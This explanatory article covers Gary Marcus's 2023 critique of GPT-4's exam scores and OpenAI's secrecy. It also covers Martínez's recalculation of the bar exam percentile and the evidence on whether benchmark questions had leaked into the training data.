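# Gary Marcus's March 2023 critique of GPT-4's exam scores and technical report

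## What OpenAI reported about GPT-4 and what Marcus objected to

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023 as the successor to GPT-3.5, the model that ran the consumer version of ChatGPT. The launch centred on exam results. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score "around the top 10% of test takers", while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, reported the scores for Fortune that afternoon and added that some key limitations persisted.

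Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, responded within days. He founded Geometric.AI, a machine learning company that Uber later bought. For years he has argued that making language models bigger will not by itself lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the breadth of human ability, and he repeated the argument in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025). In March 2023 he wrote in his Substack newsletter, then named *The Road to AI We Can Trust* and now *Marcus on AI*.

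Marcus made his critique in two posts in March 2023. The first, *GPT-4’s successes, and GPT-4’s failures*, was reprinted by the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. Marcus's *Sitemap* of his 2023 posts lists it directly after *Should we worry more about short-term AI risk or long-term AI risk?* (2023), published the day GPT-4 was released. The second post followed about a week later.

### How such a model comes to know things

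A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pre-training. Its developer collects an enormous body of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model guesses the next token in a stretch of text, and after each guess an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token slightly more probable. Over enough text, the model learns much of the grammar, facts and habits of argument in its sources, along with their mistakes. OpenAI says the data included correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. In a shorter second stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer.

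GPT-4 was released with a training cutoff of September 2021, meaning that its training data contained little or nothing from after that date. The model has almost no information about later events unless a user or a search engine supplies it. The cutoff also matters for exams, because questions published before it may have been in the training data, a problem known as contamination. The model can also present invented information as fact, which is usually called hallucination, because it produces false sentences by the same process as true ones.

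### The exams

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the testing procedure in an appendix. The procedure was more careful than a reader would guess from the headline score alone. Staff used the most recent publicly available official past papers, or practice exams from 2022 and 2023 study guides they had bought. For most multiple-choice tests, they obtained two papers, used one to adjust their method, and ran the model once on the other for the final score. The prompt contained worked examples from a similar exam, and the model wrote an explanation for each new question before choosing a letter.

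GPT-4 answered each written question once, with no adjustment beforehand. One or two outside contractors with experience grading such work marked the formal essays, and OpenAI marked other written answers against the official rubrics. OpenAI then converted points to scores using published formulas. On the multiple-choice parts of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which American universities use for postgraduate admission, the formula is the fraction of correct answers times 40, plus 130. Finally, OpenAI converted the scores to percentiles. A percentile is the share of a stated comparison group that scored lower, so it depends on the group as well as the score.

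Collaborators at Casetext, a legal technology company, and CodeX, a Stanford centre for law and computing, ran the bar exam separately. They gave GPT-4 the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE), which many US states use. Half of it is multiple choice (the MBE), and the other half, the essay section, consists of legal essays (the MEE) and practical drafting tasks (the MPT). The maximum score is 400, and the pass mark is between about 260 and 273, depending on the state.

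Several of OpenAI's choices made a flattering result less likely. The company did not train GPT-4 specifically for these exams. Where a score corresponded to a range of percentiles, its chart showed the bottom of the range. GPT-4 got the highest possible mark in Advanced Placement (AP) Biology, a test for American high school students, but because 15 percent of students get that mark, the chart put the model at the 85th percentile. Where a check found exam questions in the training data, OpenAI scored the exam with and without them and reported the lower figure. It also compared the model's scores on the multiple-choice questions before and after the human-feedback stage. The averages were 73.7% and 74.0%, which suggests that the model's ability on these questions came mainly from pre-training.

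The results below come from the report's main table, with GPT-4 in its full version, which also accepts images.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213 (~10th percentile) | 298 (~90th) |
| LSAT, for law school admission | 149 (~40th) | 163 (~88th) |
| GRE Verbal (out of 170) | 154 (~63rd) | 169 (~99th) |
| GRE Writing (out of 6) | 4 (~54th) | 4 (~54th) |
| AP English Literature (out of 5) | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
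| Codeforces rating, for programming contests | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |

GPT-4's score of 298 would pass the bar exam in every state that uses it, even if the reported percentile is wrong. But its results across exams were uneven. It did no better than GPT-3.5 on GRE Writing or AP English Literature, and it did worse on the AMC 10, a school mathematics competition, scoring 30 out of 150 against 36. For the Codeforces rating, OpenAI gave GPT-4 ten attempts at each problem in ten recent contests, and in about half of the simulated runs it solved none.

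The exam simulation was also inexact. OpenAI called its scoring rules the best available approximations of the real ones, and it converted AP scores using calculators on a public study site. The written answers came from a version of the model dated 23 February, not the final one. These differences look too small to explain a jump of 85 points on the bar exam. OpenAI also claimed less than the excitement around GPT-4 suggested. It reported "human-level performance" on professional and academic benchmarks from a model "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios".

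### What OpenAI kept back

OpenAI said little about how it had built GPT-4. It described the model as a Transformer, the standard design for language models since the late 2010s, trained on public and licensed text and then refined with human feedback. The report gave "no further details" on architecture, model size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It promised to share more with selected third parties, who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

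The GPT-4 report gives both competition and safety as reasons for withholding details. In an interview for *OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'* (Kahn, 2023), Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the secrecy was mainly about competition. He said safety would become a reason to limit information in the future, as models grew more capable. Kahn also quoted Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI, who joked that one could call it "shut on 'Open' AI" after a 98-page paper that disclosed nothing about the contents of the training set.

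The 98-page report describes how OpenAI tried to forecast GPT-4's performance from much smaller models trained in the same way. OpenAI fitted the curve $L(C) = aC^b + c$, where *C* is the amount of computing used in training, *L* is the model's final error at predicting text (its loss), and *c* is the error that no amount of computing removes. The small models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, yet the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on a set of programming problems, and registered that forecast before training had finished. It also did well, except on the easiest group of problems, where GPT-4 performed worse than predicted.

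### Marcus's first post

Marcus began by writing that "GPT-4 is amazing, and GPT-4 is a failure." He praised the model's ability to take in images, its adoption by businesses such as Khan Academy, and its results on standardized tests, where he thought it did "astonishingly well". His examples were the LSAT, the GRE and the SAT (the main American college admission test). He did not mention the bar exam. If anything, he conceded too much, since the GRE includes the writing test on which GPT-4 had not improved, and he did not mention the English and programming results, which would have supported his argument. A reader, not Marcus, complained in the comments that AI development is turning into a matter of passing standard tests.

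Marcus first objected that GPT-4 solved none of the core problems of truthfulness and reliability that he had described a year earlier in "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", an essay for the magazine Nautilus. Later in 2023, he summarized the essay as six claims in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?* The first three were that scale was not everything, that no one had a serious solution to compositionality (understanding a whole through its parts), and that hallucinations would not go away. The other three were that reliability would remain a problem, that misinformation and factuality would remain unsolved, and that large language models would not lead to AGI, which required a new paradigm.

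Marcus thought the limitations section of OpenAI's report read in some ways like a reprise of this essay. He had a point about hallucination and reliability, since OpenAI wrote there that GPT-4 had limitations similar to those of earlier GPT models, was still "not fully reliable", made simple reasoning errors, and could be confidently wrong. But the section doesn't support his larger claims about scale or the need for a new paradigm. Marcus also left out OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 hallucinated less than earlier models. Both sides agreed that the problem remained, but OpenAI measured how much it had reduced the problem, while Marcus asked whether anyone had a method for eliminating it. At that point, no one did.

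Marcus wrote that GPT-4 was clearly better than its predecessors but, as far as he could tell, "only quantitatively better", because its limits were more or less the same. He was arguing against the scaling hypothesis, the view that more data and computing power will be enough to bring language models to general intelligence. The exam results don't settle the dispute, because Marcus was sorting models by the kinds of mistakes they make, and a model can rise many percentiles by making the same kinds of mistakes less often. Most people would still see a move from the bottom tenth of bar candidates to the top tenth as a change in kind. Marcus gave no test for a qualitative gain, which weakens his position because it is hard to say what exam result could have counted against it.

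Marcus made a more concrete claim about Bing, Microsoft's search engine, whose chat function had apparently been running on GPT-4 before the public release. Bing could feed current search results to the model, which should have reduced both outdated answers and invented ones. Marcus wrote that hallucination nevertheless "remains rampant", and gave an example from the week before. One example shows that the model still hallucinated with search, but not that it did so often, as "rampant" implies. His claim that a model without search needs frequent retraining to keep up with the news was better supported. He even understated the problem, since he thought GPT-4 seemed to know little of 2023, while according to OpenAI its knowledge dropped off after September 2021.

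Marcus also called GPT-4 "a step backwards for science" because it set a precedent for "pretending to be scientific while revealing absolutely nothing". He listed missing facts, including the model's size, its architecture, the energy and number of processors used, and the data, and he reproduced OpenAI's paragraph on non-disclosure as an image. "Absolutely nothing" is too strong, since the report contains the scaling forecasts, the exam procedure and sample prompts, and the paragraph he reproduced gives the general type of model and the kinds of data. But he was right that the report left out the items he listed, which another laboratory would need in order to repeat the work.

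Marcus concluded that OpenAI's secrecy left outsiders unable to explain GPT-4's success or predict its failures. His point about explaining success is the stronger one, because a high exam score may come from reasoning about new questions or from training on similar ones, and only someone who can search the training data is well placed to tell which.

OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's average performance with some precision, but a lawyer cannot tell from the average error over a large body of text which question the model will get wrong. OpenAI also conceded that some of the model's simple errors did not fit with its competence in so many fields. Publishing the training set would not necessarily have solved the problem, since the developers had it and still described the errors as surprising.

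Marcus ended the post by saying that GPT-4 had made him more convinced that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, was right to regard such models as an off-ramp on the road to AGI. He also concluded that society was in an extremely poor position to foresee GPT-4's consequences when no one outside OpenAI knew what was in its training set or which problems it would fail on.

### The post about Microsoft's paper

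About a week later, a team at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran et al., 2023), a long study that described GPT-4 as an early and still incomplete version of an AGI system. Marcus replied the next day in *The Sparks of AGI? Or the End of Science?*, calling the paper a press release "masquerading as science". He thought its headline claim was so open to interpretation that one could ask whether a calculator was an early AGI too. He declined to go through the paper point by point and wanted to discuss secrecy instead.

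The argument is tighter than in the first post. Microsoft's authors claimed that GPT-4 had general mental abilities such as reasoning and creativity. To test that, scientists have to give the model problems it has not seen before, and they need access to the training data to know which problems are new. Outsiders had no access, so they had to take the claim on faith. Marcus added in parentheses that there had already been reports of contamination in the training data, but the text of the post does not say whose reports they were, what they had found or which tests they concerned.

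He wrote more about a related worry. Ernest Davis, his co-author on the book *Rebooting AI*, had told him that OpenAI was now adding users' experiments to the training data. If so, when a researcher tested the model with a new puzzle, the next version would be trained on that puzzle, which would no longer be a fair test. Marcus cited no document for this claim, but the interviews that Kahn published on 15 March partly support it. In them, Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, said that OpenAI had drawn partly on what people did with ChatGPT when it fine-tuned GPT-4. This shows that OpenAI used user activity in training, but not that it used particular test questions.

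Marcus ended the post with a political argument for disclosure. He wrote that Coca-Cola may keep its formula secret because the public has little stake in it, but that the public would at some point want hearings about a company whose product might give people fatal medical advice or damage democracy. OpenAI had cited safety as a reason for withholding details, but Marcus argued that safety required releasing them, since secrecy left only two companies able to do anything about the risks. He demanded transparency and wrote that without it "we must contemplate shutting these projects down".

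At the end of March, Marcus signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. When he announced it, he asked how anyone would know which systems those were, since OpenAI had published neither the architecture nor the training set. *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, which he had posted earlier the same day, described GPT-4 as "mediocre AI" that was dangerous because it was unreliable and widely deployed, rather than because of any superhuman intelligence. He also called language models a dress rehearsal for more powerful systems, a phrase he was still using at a conference in December 2025, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). He did not discuss exam scores in either post.

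### Who disputed the exam scores

Marcus did not dispute the bar exam percentile in either of his two main posts. He accepted the standardized test results in general but argued that they did not address the problems he cared about. Others doubted the scores from the start. Kahn mentioned on 15 March that some machine learning experts, whom he did not name, suspected the exam performance was less impressive than it seemed.

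Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made the detailed case in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. They argued that OpenAI might have tested the model on data it was trained on, and that exams written for people are a poor measure of a machine in any case. They shared Marcus's complaint about secrecy, but the evidence on contamination comes from them and the researchers they cite. They also criticized the use of exams, but they repeated the 90th-percentile figure without challenging the calculation behind it. Martínez (2023) challenged that calculation in May 2023 in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, which re-examined whom the model had outscored.

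## How the bar exam percentile was calculated and recalculated

Law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito and Casetext's Shang Gao and Pablo Arredondo ran the bar exam test that OpenAI reported. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) describe giving an early version of GPT-4 all three parts of the Uniform Bar Exam and scoring it at about 297 points out of 400. They had posted a draft in March 2023. The team documented the score at length but gave the percentile only one sentence, so the two need to be checked separately.

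### How the team ran the exam

For the MBE, the team used a 200-question practice exam of official past questions. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the real exam, had designed the practice exam to mimic a full-length test. The essay section came from the July 2022 exam, the most recent one whose questions were public. OpenAI itself checked GPT-4's training data and found none of the questions in it.

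The team gave the model each multiple-choice question separately, told it to respond as if taking the bar exam, and asked for its three best answers in order. One version of the prompt also asked for a justification with legal authority. Neither version included worked examples. The team tried both versions at three settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, and ran every combination three times. Over these 18 runs, GPT-4 got 75.7% of the questions right, compared with 49.2% for ChatGPT and about 68% for the average human candidate.

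GPT-4 did best on contracts, scoring 88.1% compared with 70% for students on the NCBE's study platform. It beat those students in five of the seven subjects but did worse in constitutional law and in torts, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. For about 15% of the torts questions, the right answer was not among its top three choices.

The team intervened more in the essay section. They found that GPT-4 wrote in more detail when it answered one part of a question at a time, so they lightly reworded each part as a full sentence and submitted it separately. A human candidate gets the whole question and must divide half an hour among its parts. Two members of the team, a tenured law professor and a licensed attorney, marked the answers out of six. Their standard was the "representative good answers" that state bars select from real candidates' work and publish.

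GPT-4 averaged 4.2 on both the essays and the drafting tasks, where a four is generally a pass. ChatGPT averaged 3.0 on the essays and 2.8 on the drafting tasks. GPT-4's best essay, on evidence, got 5.0, and its worst, on civil procedure, got 3.5. GPT-4 had trouble working out who should receive the assets of an invalid trust, and it misapplied the Rule Against Perpetuities, which many lawyers find one of the hardest parts of property law.

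The MBE result converted to 157 points out of 200. The essays added 84 out of 120 and the drafting tasks 56 out of 80, for a total of 297. OpenAI reported 298, probably because it used a different multiple-choice score. According to a footnote in the draft by Katz and colleagues, the 297 uses the average of all the multiple-choice runs, while the best combination of prompt and settings would have given 298 or more.

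### Where the 90th percentile came from

The percentile appeared in the next footnote of the draft, where Katz and colleagues wrote that GPT-4's score would be "approaching the 90th percentile" on "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration". They said the chart was generally available online but did not identify it. Katz's university, Illinois Tech, omitted "approaching" from its announcement, *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, which placed GPT-4 in the 90th percentile and gave 75 percent, the multiple-choice result, as the score for the whole exam.

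OpenAI's technical report gave no source either, according to Martínez, who was then a doctoral student in cognitive science at MIT and had a law degree from Harvard. In an appendix, OpenAI explained how it had converted scores on the SAT, the GRE and several other exams, and attributed the remaining percentiles to "official score distributions". Martínez went through the documents OpenAI listed and found nothing about the bar exam. The NCBE does not release percentiles for the UBE, and states almost always publish only pass rates.

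That leaves unofficial charts, and the best known come from Illinois. Before adopting the UBE in July 2019, the state ran its own similar exam and published percentile charts, which candidates elsewhere used to estimate their standing. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), Katz and his colleagues had used the results for February 2019. That chart puts a score of 290 at the 85th percentile and 300 at the 90th, so 298 is at about the 89th. The team read the chart correctly, but people who take the bar exam in February are not typical candidates.

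### Martínez's recalculation

Most February candidates have already failed in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 people were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. Repeaters do much worse. In Illinois in February 2023, 35% of them passed, compared with 62% of first-timers. The median score on the February chart was about 264, which would fail in most states, while the July median was about 282. Martínez looked up GPT-4's score on the most recent July chart, from 2018, and found that it was at about the 68th percentile.

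Martínez thought even this figure was too generous. About 23% of July candidates nationally are repeaters, who score 16 points lower than first-timers on the MBE alone. Leaving them out avoids counting the same person again after each failure. And if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with lawyers, the comparison group should include only people who passed. No published chart covers first-timers or people who passed, so he estimated their scores with a normal distribution (a bell curve), which needs only a mean and a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the mean.

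The NCBE had published a mean MBE score of 143.8 for first-timers. Because examiners scale the essay section to match the MBE, Martínez assumed the same mean for both halves and added them to get 287.6. For the standard deviation he used New York, which has the most candidates. The share of first-timers who fail there shows how far the pass mark lies below the mean, measured in standard deviations. If *x* is the pass mark, *μ* the mean and *z* that distance, the standard deviation is

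$$\sigma = \frac{x - \mu}{z}$$

Martínez did not print the result, but the percentiles in his tables fit a value of about 35. GPT-4's distance from the mean is then

$$z = \frac{298 - 287.6}{35} \approx 0.30$$

About 62% of a normal distribution lies below that point, which puts GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile of first-timers. To compare it with people who passed, Martínez removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. Of every 100 first-timers in this model, 31 fail and 69 pass. GPT-4 outscored 62 of the 100, including all 31 who failed, so it outscored 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%.

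He repeated the exercise for each half of the exam. His estimates of GPT-4's percentile were as follows.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | MBE | Essay section |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | ~90th | ~95th | ~69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | ~68th | ~86th | ~48th |
| First-time candidates | ~62nd | ~79th | ~42nd |
| Candidates who passed | ~45th | ~69th | ~15th |

The model is rough, but no plausible correction would put GPT-4 back in the top 10%. For 298 to reach the 90th percentile of first-timers, the standard deviation would have to be about 8 points. Fewer than one first-timer in a hundred would then fail in New York, where the pass mark is 266. Katz and colleagues wrote that roughly one candidate in five fails at the first attempt. If that were the failure rate at New York's pass mark, the standard deviation would be about 26, and GPT-4 would be at the 66th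 percentile of first-timers and the 55th of those who passed. Changing the assumptions barely affects the first-timer percentile but has a larger effect on the percentile among those who passed.

The 15th percentile on essays is probably somewhat too low. To get it, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 135, half the usual pass mark, on the essay section. But states generally don't set a minimum score for each part, and some people become lawyers because a strong MBE score makes up for weak essays. Martínez conceded that the assumption was implausible, though he expected the errors in the two halves to cancel out.

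Martínez's paper also gives two figures for GPT-4's percentile among people who passed. The results section and the table say 45th, while the abstract and the discussion say 48th. The 48th is probably left over from an earlier version, since the abstract dated May 2023 put GPT-4 at the 63rd percentile of first-timers and the 48th of those who passed. Martínez later changed how he estimated the standard deviation, and he seems to have updated the first-timer figure everywhere but the other only in places. Under his published method, GPT-4's score falls at the 45th percentile, and the 48th corresponds to a score of 300.

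GPT-3.5's percentile also drops in the recalculation, from around the 10th in OpenAI's report to about the 2nd among first-time test takers. GPT-4 therefore still improves on GPT-3.5 by about 60 percentile points, which Martínez called impressive.

### Whether the score itself was right

All of these percentiles depend on the score of 298 being correct. Martínez checked the multiple-choice half by rerunning the same questions with the same two prompts at five temperature settings, five times for each combination. GPT-4 averaged 75.6% over the 50 runs, almost exactly the original 75.7%. Neither the temperature nor the choice of prompt made a significant difference.

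A bigger change to the prompt did affect accuracy. When Martínez wrote only "Please answer the following question" above each question, accuracy fell to 70.9%. When he added sample questions with answers and explanations to the team's best-performing setup, it rose to 79.5%. Those results correspond to about 150 and 164 points on the exam's scale, or the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-timers on the MBE. The original prompts fell in between, so the team had not picked an unusually favourable one. Even with the best prompt and the same essay marks, GPT-4's total would have been 304, about the 68th percentile of first-timers in his model.

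Martínez had more doubts about the essays. Official graders train beforehand and work from detailed guidelines and a point sheet for each question. They start by marking the same 30 essays, without knowing who wrote them, until they agree on what each mark means. Katz and his colleagues reported no rubric and no training in bar exam grading, and the two main markers knew they were reading a model's work. The sample answers were a weak substitute for a rubric. They came from candidates who had passed in Maryland, but the state did not publish their marks, so a marker could not tell whether an answer of similar quality deserved a four or a six.

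In the draft, Katz and colleagues wrote that peers had independently assessed "blinded samples" of the answers and had given marks at least as high as the team's. In the final paper, they called these "selected samples", which is a weaker safeguard. They added that they had debated every mark, aiming to be somewhat conservative, and acknowledged that they could not replicate the official process. They also put the model's answers online so readers could judge for themselves.

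The conversion of marks into points adds uncertainty to a score that already depended on two people's judgement. The team's 84 and 56 points match the result of dividing 4.2 by six and multiplying by the points available. In a real exam, written scores are scaled to the MBE, so the value of a 4.2 depends on how well the other candidates wrote. The shortcut doesn't look badly wrong, since it turns a passing mark of four into 133 points out of 200, close to half the usual pass mark of 270.

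Martínez also found the essay marks surprising given GPT-4's other results. GPT-4 had not improved on GPT-3.5 in any of the three other writing exams that OpenAI reported, and he cited work by Andrew Blair-Stanek and colleagues in which it got below-average grades on law school exams. These results are a reason to suspect the bar essay marks were too high, but they don't prove it.

Small marking errors would greatly affect GPT-4's essay percentile. Martínez calculated that scoring nine points lower on the essay section would have dropped it from the 42nd percentile of first-timers to the 24th on that section. Its total would have been 289, or about the 52nd percentile overall. To fail in a state with a pass mark of 270, it would have had to lose 28 points, which means an average essay mark of about 3.4 instead of the 4.2 the team gave. Martínez thought the marks would have to be "wildly inaccurate"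 for that to happen. An error that large would equal about two-thirds of the gap the same markers found between GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

### What the researchers and OpenAI replied

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th percentile despite the recalculation. They considered it conservative because they had discarded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with candidates from before the Covid-19 pandemic. They said anecdotal evidence suggested that law students had learned less since then. They agreed with Martínez that the lack of published score distributions made it difficult to convert any score to a percentile.

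Neither of their reasons addresses the number of repeaters in February. The July chart also dates from before the pandemic, and it puts GPT-4's score at the 68th percentile. Higher essay marks would have raised that percentile, but reaching the 90th on the July chart took about 320 points. With the same MBE score, GPT-4 would have needed an average of about 4.9 out of six on the essay section to get there.

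The two professors also said that the final version of their paper would correct "points of confusion and misunderstanding" in the public debate. That version appeared in April 2024. Its main text, like the draft's, compares GPT-4's total score with the states' pass marks and gives no percentile for the whole exam. Katz and colleagues list Martínez's paper among their references but do not discuss it in the main text. In a later draft of his paper, Martínez thanked Katz for his comments.

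OpenAI did not defend the calculation when a reporter for Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* asked about Martínez's findings. A spokesperson pointed to a page in the technical report's appendix, where the relevant line says that collaborators at Casetext and Stanford CodeX ran the exam but doesn't explain how the percentile was calculated. The article also makes GPT-4 look worse than Martínez found it to be, because it mistakenly presents the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on essays as comparisons with first-time candidates. Those figures compared the model with people who passed.

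GPT-4 therefore still passed, though its essay marks are somewhat uncertain. The "top 10%" figure is accurate only for a February exam in which most candidates had failed before, which OpenAI's phrase "test takers" did not indicate. Compared with an ordinary July group, GPT-4 did better than about two in three candidates. Marcus was not involved in this dispute.

Later researchers have used the same multiple-choice questions to test how well smaller models perform. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues further trained two of Meta's freely downloadable models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, on up to 1,514 bar questions using a single graphics processor. Llama 3 typically got 54% right after training on 20 questions from each of the seven subjects, and Llama 2 reached 37%. The best configuration of Llama 3 scored 67%, just under the human average of 67.5%.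 Both models were small and already dated in 2025, so these results don't show how the strongest models of 2025 or 2026 would score.

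## Whether GPT-4 had seen the questions, and what secrecy prevented

A score of 298 on the bar exam means little if the model had already read the questions with their answers. Most of OpenAI's exams came from publicly available material, so contamination was a serious possibility. OpenAI checked for it and reported the results for each exam. Nobody outside the company could repeat the check because it requires the training data.

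### How OpenAI's check worked

OpenAI first removed everything except letters and digits from the exam questions and the training data. It then picked three 50-character pieces at random from each question. OpenAI counted a question as contaminated if any of its three pieces appeared in the training data, and recalculated the score without the contaminated questions.

This method is good at catching near-exact copies. Suppose a question is 600 characters long after the spaces and symbols are gone. A 50-character piece can start at any of 551 positions. If a copy in the training data differs by one character in the middle, 50 of those pieces contain the changed character and no longer match. The check misses the copy only if all three draws come from those 50, and the probability of that is

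$$\left(\frac{50}{551}\right)^3 \approx 0.00075$$

or about one in 1,300. More changes make a miss much more likely. With five changes spread evenly through the question, the probability is about 9%, and with ten it is about 75%. If there is a change every 50 characters, no piece matches and the check always fails. Fifty characters without spaces is roughly ten English words, so a thorough paraphrase gets through too.

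Narayanan and Kapoor called the method "superficial and sloppy" in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. They wrote that it would miss a problem whose names and numbers had changed. That is likely for a short arithmetic problem, which has a name or number every few words, but less likely for a bar exam question, which has long stretches of story between names and numbers. They preferred comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts get similar lists. But they conceded that there is no objective answer to how similar is too similar.

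The check can also flag questions the model never saw. OpenAI searched for the text of the question and any accompanying passage but ignored the answers. An English literature exam reprints poems and pages from novels, and the training data may contain the novel without the exam. Such false matches were probably common. OpenAI took its AP essay questions from the 2022 exams, which were given after the September 2021 training cutoff, yet the check flagged all six essay questions in the two English exams. The training data included a small amount of later text, but a simpler explanation is that the check matched the source passages.

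These are some of the results for the version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

| Exam | Questions flagged | Score on all questions | Score without flagged questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 0% | 298 | 298 |
| LSAT | 39% | 163 | 169 |
| GRE Quantitative | 35% | 163 | 165 |
| GRE Verbal | 25% | 169 | 169 |
| AP US History | 73% | 5 | 5 |
| AP English Literature | 92% | 2 | None given |
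| GRE Writing | 100% | 4 | None given |

On the LSAT, GPT-4 answered 64% of the flagged questions correctly and 84% of the others. Removing the flagged questions therefore raised its score from 163 to 169, or from about the 88th percentile to the 97th. If GPT-4 had memorized the answers to the flagged questions, it should have done better on them. It did do better on the flagged questions in the multiple-choice part of AP English Literature, where it got 76% of them right and 60% of the rest, though only ten questions were unflagged. Across all the exams, OpenAI found that removing flagged questions lowered scores about as often as it raised them, and concluded that contamination had little effect overall.

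The conclusion holds for the copies the check could find. If the training data included reworded versions of some unflagged LSAT questions, OpenAI was comparing one contaminated group with another. The flagged questions may also have been harder. A rise of six points is good evidence that word-for-word copying did not inflate the LSAT score, but it is little evidence about whether paraphrases did.

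GRE Writing had only two questions, and the check flagged both, so none were left to rescore. GPT-4 still did no better than an average candidate. Seeing an essay topic in advance helps much less than seeing the answer to a multiple-choice question, because the candidate still has to write the essay.

OpenAI also disclosed that it had not checked the data from the human-feedback stage for exam questions, though it thought this much smaller set was unlikely to contain any particular one. It found that parts of BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, had accidentally entered the training data, and it left BIG-bench out of its results. Every BIG-bench file carried a marker so that developers could find and exclude it. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, cite the leak as evidence that such markers don't work unless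 developers look for them.

In another case, OpenAI deliberately trained GPT-4 on problems from a benchmark. GSM-8K is a set of school arithmetic problems, divided into a training part and a test part. OpenAI included some of the training part in GPT-4's training data to improve its mathematical reasoning, along with training problems from a harder set called MATH. GPT-4 then scored 92.0% on the test part of GSM-8K. OpenAI advised readers to treat the result as something between a test of general ability and a test the model had specifically prepared for.

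### The evidence from programming contests

The strongest evidence of memorization came from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests and publishes contestants' solutions afterwards. Soon after GPT-4's release, Horace He, a machine learning engineer, gave it problems from the site's easiest category. GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. The sample was small, but if age made no difference, the probability that the ten solved problems would be exactly the ten old ones is 1 in 184,756.

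Codeforces problems might have become harder over the years, which would produce the same pattern without any memorization. Narayanan and Kapoor checked for this by testing problems from different times in 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September and none from after 12 September. A gradual rise in difficulty would not produce such a sudden break in the same month as the training cutoff. When they gave GPT-4 only a problem's title, it also included a link to the contest the problem came from, though the contest's round number was off by one. GPT-4 had no internet access, so it must have learned the link in training.

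Roberts and colleagues later ran a much larger study. They collected 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it, and counted how often each was mentioned on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If GPT-4 had memorized solutions, it should have done better on problems that were mentioned more often. It did so on the older problems, even after they adjusted for difficulty. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of mentions increased the odds of passing a test by 4.5%. For the newer problems the increase was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points.

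The effect is small, but it disappears at the cutoff, which is hard to explain without contamination. If the popular problems had been easier in some way the difficulty ratings did not capture, popularity should still have predicted success after the cutoff. Roberts and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out every hidden difference between the two periods. They also found that GPT-4 did better on easier problems in both periods, which suggests that it was not relying on memory alone.

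Roberts and colleagues ran the same test on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. GPT-4 solved none of the puzzles published after its training cutoff, but it had to give the final number without running any code, which makes the failure less damning. It is more suspicious that GPT-4 gave the right number for some older puzzles, and did so more often for those with more mentions on GitHub.

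This evidence does not show that OpenAI's published Codeforces rating was inflated. As Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, the rating was very low and came from recent contests. The contamination would have misled someone who tested GPT-4 on old problems and expected it to do equally well on new ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor also made an exception for the bar exam, because they inferred from the involvement of Casetext and Stanford's CodeX that the questions were new. Only the essay questions were clearly newer than GPT-4's training cutoff. The multiple-choice half reused official past questions, and the evidence against contamination there is OpenAI's check.

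For the other exams, they thought contamination was likely but had no direct evidence of it. They suggested that sensitivity to wording would be a sign of memorization, and cited an example from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in which ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, got a business school question wrong after small changes to it. A reader who tried Mitchell's question on GPT-4 commented that the newer model answered correctly every time.

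### How GPT-4 did on new questions

If GPT-4's exam scores depended on memorized questions, they should fall when the questions are new. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they knew of no clean way to separate the non-coding questions by date, but the AP essay and problem sections from 2022 were all newer than GPT-4's training cutoff. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 got 95% of the available points on those sections in US History, 85% in Biology and 50% in Calculus.

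GPT-4 also did better on other programming problems. In *Sparks*, the Microsoft researchers tested it on 100 problems that LeetCode, a site for practising for job interviews, had posted after 8 October 2022, and it performed at roughly the level of human users. LeetCode problems often circulate as interview questions before the site posts them, so some may have been in the training data anyway.

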